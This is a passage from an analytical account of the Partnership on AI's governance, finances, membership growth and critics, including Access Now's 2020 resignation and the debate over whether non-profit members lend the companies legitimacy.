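All six founding companies were on that roster, but it is unclear whether they all still have seats in late 2026. In 2025 the Partnership on AI (PAI) announced three replacements that kept the numbers even. Helen King succeeded Ben Coppin for Google DeepMind, Roslyn Docktor succeeded Rossi for IBM, and Christina Colclough, who advises on workers' rights, joined as William Covington of the University of Washington left. But PAI named only King and Colclough as new directors in its web report on the year, which leaves IBM's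 seat in doubt. Apple's seat is also unclear, because Holland became Chair Emeritus when his term ended in 2026 and PAI did not name a successor from Apple in the announcement, though Horvitz had remained a full director for some months after the same change of title.

### The executive directors

The Partnership on AI had no executive director for its first year. In October 2017 it appointed Terah Lyons, who came from a fellowship at the Mozilla Foundation and had not worked for any of the founders. Before the fellowship, she had advised the US chief technology officer at the White House, where she helped run the Obama administration's initiative on the future of AI.

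Lyons had to build most of the organisation. Under the January statement, an Executive Steering Committee was to commission and evaluate PAI's work, but nine months later she still had to create one, set priorities for each Pillar and start the working groups. She is the only person listed with pay on the 2017 tax return.

Lyons and Horvitz announced in *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* that Lyons would leave on 31 January 2021. Rebecca Finlay, a PAI director and vice-president of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, would replace her, at first in an acting role.

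### Income and spending

PAI's tax returns give its income and spending for every year since 2017. The figures below, from ProPublica's database, are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
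| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

PAI took in $17.7 million in its first two years, nearly all of it from donations, and spent less than $4 million. This fits the founders' promise of several years of support, because American charities generally record a firm multi-year pledge as income when the donor makes it. PAI then relied partly on its savings, running a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023. Its net assets fell by more than half before it ran a surplus of about $650,000 in 2024.

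Pay made up nearly two thirds of PAI's spending in 2024. PAI also spent about $638,000 on its offices that year but earned $523,000 in rent, presumably by subletting part of the space.

### Companies and foundations

The public returns omit donors' names, and PAI does not seem to have published how much of its early funding came from companies and how much from foundations. The best evidence is a $1 million grant the MacArthur Foundation made in 2017 for two years of general operations, equal to about 6% of PAI's revenue for 2017 and 2018. Other foundations may have given too, but the founding companies probably supplied most of the rest.

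Foundations later became a more important source of money. An older version of PAI's governance page lists six as current funders, including Ford, Knight and Sloan. *PAI annual report 2025* (Partnership on AI, 2026) attributes 53% of revenue to corporate sources and 47% to philanthropy. The corporate share covers all corporate donors, so the founding companies' share must be smaller, but PAI has not disclosed it. In May 2026, PAI received another $500,000 from Humanity AI, a fund that ten foundations set up (Partnership on AI, 2026).

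The tax returns also show how far PAI relies on large donors. To remain a public charity, it normally has to show that at least a third of its support comes from a broad public. The calculation covers five years and counts gifts from any one private donor only up to 2% of total support. PAI's total support for 2020 to 2024 was $35.0 million, so the cap was about $700,000 per donor. It received $33.3 million in gifts, of which $15.0 million was above the cap. PAI still passed the test, with 52% of its support counting as public.

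Donors who each gave more than $700,000 over those five years therefore provided at least 45% of all gifts. Their true share is higher because the $15.0 million excludes the first $700,000 from each of them. Not all of these donors were companies. The MacArthur Foundation, for example, awarded PAI $1.55 million in 2020 and 2022.

### How independent the money made it

These figures make Horvitz's claim look more plausible than it would have in 2017. No single sector now pays for everything, and the early surplus gave PAI some protection. At the end of 2018 it had enough to cover almost two years of spending at its 2019 rate, so it could have survived a quarrel with one of its founders. By the end of 2024 its net assets would have lasted about ten months. Losing all its corporate donors at once would force PAI to make deep cuts, though the savings would be tiny for the companies.

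The figures cannot show whether donors influenced PAI's decisions. Donors are represented on both the corporate and nonprofit sides of the board. Among the nonprofits, MacArthur was funding PAI while Sears was vice-chair, and Lori McGlinchey of the Ford Foundation became a director in 2024.

PAI's main safeguard against undue corporate influence over its agenda is a rule that treats "primary corporate funding" as general support, which a company cannot reserve for a particular project. The word "primary" leaves room for exceptions, and the Partnership on AI (2024) announced one in December 2024. A gift from Microsoft, in Horvitz's honour, established a fund for the SAIGE Council, a new group of expert advisers whose job includes informing PAI's "agenda-setting". PAI did not disclose the amount. A founding company had therefore paid for a specific body that advises PAI on what to work on,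 which is close to what the rule was meant to prevent. PAI later wrote that the council would help its work meet the highest standards of independence, and the experts may well do that.

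## How non-profit groups joined and how much say they had

Many Partners have no board seat, so the equal split of seats does not show how much influence they have. In her 2018 testimony to Congress, Lyons called PAI a "multi-stakeholder body", meaning one in which companies deliberate with the groups their products affect. She argued that a gulf between the developers of AI and the people who live with it would limit progress and cause harm.

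A non-profit that joins a body like the Partnership on AI (PAI) may not be consulted, and even if it is, companies may not change what they do. Membership, consultation and influence over companies therefore need separate evidence. PAI's published figures mostly cover membership, while its critics mostly complain that non-profits lack influence.

### From 32 Partners to more than 150

By the spring of 2017 three non-profits had joined the founding companies: the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the American Civil Liberties Union and OpenAI. On 16 May the Partnership on AI announced 22 more partners. Eight were companies, such as Intel, Salesforce and Sony. The 14 non-profits included Human Rights Watch, UNICEF and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online.

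PAI gave the new total as 32, which is right only if Google and DeepMind count as two companies. The total then consists of seven founding companies, three earlier non-profits and 22 newcomers. On this count, non-profits already outnumbered companies by 17 to 15.

In October the Partnership on AI added 21 organizations, bringing its total to 53. Four were companies, including the chip maker NVIDIA. The other 17 were non-profit or academic organizations, including Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI.

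Most Partners were non-profits, but that did not make most of them critics of the companies. About half of those 17 were university departments or research centres, and only Amnesty and Article 19, a free-expression group, were mainly human rights campaigners. Partnership on AI's *New Partners To Strengthen Global Community of Practice* lists nine organisations with a similar mix, including Access Now, a digital rights group; BSR, a non-profit that works with more than 250 member companies; and a think tank that promotes data-driven innovation.

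Baidu became the first Chinese company to join PAI in October 2018, when PAI had more than 70 members, Dai reported in the South China Morning Post. Lyons said that any conversation about the future of AI without China was "an incomplete conversation", and PAI called Baidu's admission the beginning of its own entrance into China. Baidu left in 2020. It gave financial reasons and said it was discussing a renewal, according to IndiaAI, an Indian government website. IndiaAI linked the departure to growing tension between the United States and China. Baidu is not on PAI's lists of Partners for 2024 or 2025.

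Ten more organisations joined in November 2018, including the BBC, the New York Times and WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights. The Partnership on AI (2018) was particularly pleased to have media organisations, because AI was making it easier to fake news and images.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) had over 100 Partners in 13 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2019*. Growth then slowed, and PAI still had just over 100 in October 2020. Its *2024 Annual Report* listed 128 Partners in 16 countries. PAI counted more than 140 in October 2025 and had more than 150 by July 2026.

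Some of the best-known rights groups left during this expansion. EFF, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty are missing from the 2024 list and from the one the Partnership on AI published for 2025. It is unclear why they left, and it may not have been in protest. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, joined in October 2017, and its *Partnership on AI welcomes Demos, Ingka Group* (2024) lists it again as a new Partner. The ACLU, Article 19 and AI Now were still Partners in 2025.

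None of the 15 organisations that joined in October 2025 and April 2026 is a general human rights organisation like those that joined in 2017. The 15 include South Korea's AI Safety Institute, a company that tests AI systems, the law firm DLA Piper and Thorn, a charity that works against the sexual abuse of children. The Partnership on AI said the five that joined in April would add to its capacity in law, research, technical standards, public infrastructure and economic foresight.

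### How Partners took part

Working groups were at first the main way for Partners to contribute. Each Partner chose which groups to join, and each group had one co-chair from a company and one from a non-profit. For example, Elonnai Hickok of the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, co-chaired the group on labour and co-led its meeting in San Francisco in November 2018, according to the Centre's *Building a Community of Practice*.

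According to Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters*, PAI wanted the organisations developing AI, many of which were members, to put the working groups' answers into practice. But the groups could only make recommendations. PAI's rule was that Partners would contribute to its decisions collectively "but never individually dictate" them. This prevented a company from forcing PAI to rewrite a report, but also prevented a rights group from insisting on a recommendation.

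Partners also met once a year. The first meeting was in Berlin in October 2017, where PAI says it established its core values. Doteveryone, a small British charity, wrote in *We’re joining the Partnership on AI* that it looked forward to contributing to the discussions there about making AI fairer and more accountable. Representatives of more than 80 members met in San Francisco the following year, according to PAI's *Building a Community of Practice*. PAI's *Co-Creating the Future of Responsible AI* describes a two-day meeting of over 200 people in London in September 2019. In 2020 the meeting moved online.

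All this took time, and companies could pay their staff for it. Lyons acknowledged that much of the work was voluntary and that civil society organisations faced "unique challenges" in supporting it. PAI had planned to support them, and in 2017 it promised a Civil Society Fellowship. It launched a fellowship programme in 2019, but it is not clear whether this was the one it had promised, or whether it paid for anyone at a small charity to take part.

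PAI later relied more on steering committees. Its philanthropy committee, set up in 2024, included the heads of AI Now and the research institute Data & Society, as well as a representative of Amazon Web Services. So PAI was still consulting some of the industry's critics, at least on philanthropy.

It is much harder to tell whose advice PAI took. PAI publishes the names of its members, but it rarely revealed which of them had contributed to a policy paper, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). Readers could see that the ACLU and Amnesty were members, but usually not whether either had helped with a recommendation or agreed with it.

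### The charge of lending legitimacy

Rodrigo Ochigame, the MIT researcher who opposed PAI's statement on California's bail law, made the best-known case against non-profit membership in The Intercept. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Respected non-profits make PAI's recommendations more credible than the companies could make them alone.
2. The non-profits cannot make PAI take a position that the companies oppose, and cannot make the companies follow one.
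3. PAI's recommendations therefore stay within limits that suit the companies, but they carry the non-profits' good name.
4. So the non-profits' membership mainly serves the companies, whatever the non-profits intend.

One of Ochigame's colleagues wrote in an email that PAI's association with the ACLU, MIT and others "practically ends up serving a legitimating function". The colleague added that no non-profit had "any power in PAI".

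PAI more or less accepts that non-profits make it credible. Lyons told Congress that trust was critical to AI adoption, and that a framework of best practices had to include the affected groups, partly "for public acceptance".

Non-profits had some power because they held half the board seats and could together block a proposal. Blocking a proposal stops PAI from acting, but it does not make a company do anything. A company can ignore a recommendation it dislikes and remain a member, whereas a non-profit that dislikes one can only object or leave.

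It is harder to judge whether PAI's recommendations stay within limits that suit the companies. Ochigame thought they consistently did, because PAI favoured technical adjustments over bans. PAI's opposition to PATTERN in 2020 was a weak test of this, since its major companies did not sell pretrial risk scores, the nearest equivalent. Facial recognition was a better test because, according to Ochigame, Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon were all in that market.

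In a complaint about PAI to the hedge fund manager David Siegel, Joichi Ito of the Media Lab wrote, "I don't feel civil society is well represented in the industry groups." According to Ochigame, who was present, Ito and Suleyman met in January 2019 and discussed the problem and how the promotion of "AI ethics" had become a "whitewashing" effort. Both claimed that their original intentions had been nobler. In a message planning the meeting, Ito wrote that Suleyman had meant PAI to be "much more substantive", and that it was "just taking the trajectory that these things take".

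This account is striking if accurate, but Ochigame opposed PAI and paraphrased the conversation. Ito wrote the quoted message, so it is not direct evidence of what Suleyman thought. Neither man responded to requests for comment. In the meeting, "whitewashing" also seems to have referred to AI ethics in general, while the message was about PAI.

People now usually call this "ethics-washing". Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics washing and us washing*, defines it as appearing to take an ethical worry about AI seriously and then tactfully dismissing it. The term suggests insincerity, but Ochigame's argument does not depend on that. If the companies gain credibility and give up nothing, they benefit from membership whether or not Suleyman was sincere.

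Ochigame concluded that academic and non-profit organisations should quit PAI, say so publicly and form a rival alliance. A colleague suggested that the Media Lab give the money it spent supporting PAI to groups doing more substantial work on criminal justice. Ochigame attributed Ito's decision to stay to convenient ties between universities and business. Ito regarded Siegel, for example, as a potential funder. But by leaving, the Media Lab would have lost its chance to object from inside, and the companies would still have had dozens of other non-profits in the partnership.

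### Access Now and facial recognition

Access Now quit PAI in October 2020, about a year after joining. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it said it wanted to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms". It called ethical principles only a first step and said governments had to follow them with binding safeguards. PAI was poorly equipped to meet these ambitions because it had no power to enforce anything.

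Access Now published its resignation letter on 13 October, four days after that year's online meeting of Partners ended. The tone was friendly, and the group wrote that it had learned from its peers. But it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in PAI, and had not seen PAI change member companies' attitude or get them to consult civil society systematically.

Access Now also disagreed with PAI about method. It supported human rights impact assessments, which are studies of how a system could affect people's rights, and "red lines" that nobody may cross. In particular, it wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that make mass surveillance possible. Access Now thought PAI's members differed too widely for their joint work ever to match these positions.

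PAI had Partners on both sides of that dispute. The ACLU, Amnesty and EFF had led or supported bans in American cities, state legislatures and Congress, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known vendors of facial recognition. PAI published an educational guide to the technology in 2020 but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Lyons told VentureBeat that PAI decided case by case where it could have the most impact and was not always in the best position to take a stance. She said it could still make sure the debate was well informed.

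Speaking only when members broadly agree is a reasonable policy for a forum whose members disagree, since it cannot always adopt the position of its most demanding member. But the policy lets a vendor prevent PAI from calling for a ban simply by being a member, and sales continue in the meantime. Access Now regarded this kind of surveillance as fundamentally incompatible with human rights, and Tenet 6(e) commits members to opposing uses of AI that violate those rights. PAI never ruled on whether the Tenet applied.

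Like facial recognition, the power of technology companies was an awkward subject that PAI had not addressed. A week before the resignation, a committee of the US House of Representatives had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, all founding companies, were monopolies. Lyons said PAI had produced no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies, although it had started a project on sharing the wealth from AI more widely.

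During the protests over racial justice in June 2020, Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition technology to American police, apparently because of pressure from outside PAI. In AI Now Institute's *Big tech juggles ethical pledges on facial recognition*, the institute's co-founder Meredith Whittaker credited "organizing and socially informed research" and said she did not believe the companies had had a change of heart. AI Now was a Partner, so some of the pressure came from PAI's members, though not through PAI.

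Access Now's complaint about consultation is more damaging than its disagreement over the ban, because a multistakeholder body has little purpose if its companies do not regularly listen to the other members. It can still be a good forum without endorsing a ban.

### Whether companies changed their practice

Lyons replied that changing an industry takes time. PAI had run programmes for only two years, she told VentureBeat, and was already seeing "incremental choices" that companies had made because they took part. She mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had joined the Deepfake Detection Challenge. She also said PAI's work on fairness had influenced how companies handled the issue internally, but declined to name the companies. Joining a contest is a small change in practice, and outsiders cannot check what unnamed companies did.

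PAI has more specific examples from later years. The Partnership on AI lists these on its tenth-anniversary timeline:

- In 2022 Google DeepMind adopted PAI's recommendations on "data enrichment", the work of people who label and check the data that AI systems learn from.
- The same year Meta cited PAI's guidance on publishing AI research responsibly when it released OPT-175B, a large language model.
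- Conversations at the 2019 meeting of Partners inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a technical standard for recording where images and videos come from.

DeepMind's case is the best evidence that PAI could influence a founding company. DeepMind, a leading laboratory, adopted PAI's 2021 guidance on a matter that affects workers' conditions within about a year of its publication. Meta's case is weaker evidence, because a company can cite guidance without letting it affect a decision. Several companies in the coalition were probably already thinking about the problem, and it is hard to know what they would have done without PAI.

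PAI wrote all three descriptions and chose which cases to put on its timeline. None of the cases involved giving up a product, so they do not rebut Ochigame's charge that companies accept adjustments and resist restrictions. They count against Access Now's broader claim that PAI had no influence on its members, though both cases from 2022 came after Access Now had left.

PAI went further with its 2023 Synthetic Media Framework, a set of voluntary practices for making and sharing AI-generated media. Organisations that support the framework must write a case study of how they have applied it. By the end of 2024, 16 had done so, including Adobe, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and non-profits such as WITNESS and Thorn. Because supporters describe their own conduct, a case study is better evidence of what a company is willing to disclose than of how it usually behaves.

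No independent study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured PAI's effect on its members, but research on the wider industry gives some reason for caution. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on social and environmental issues, assessed 200 technology companies and found that 77 had published AI principles. None showed proof of conducting comprehensive human rights impact assessments of its AI systems, the method that Access Now had favoured. The sample was not limited to PAI's members, so the result does not measure PAI's influence.

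Finlay made a similar point when the Partnership on AI (PAI) announced the Global AI Progress Hub, saying that the field has principles but lacks "proof". Some Partners are helping to pay for the hub, which PAI plans to open to the public in the spring of 2027.
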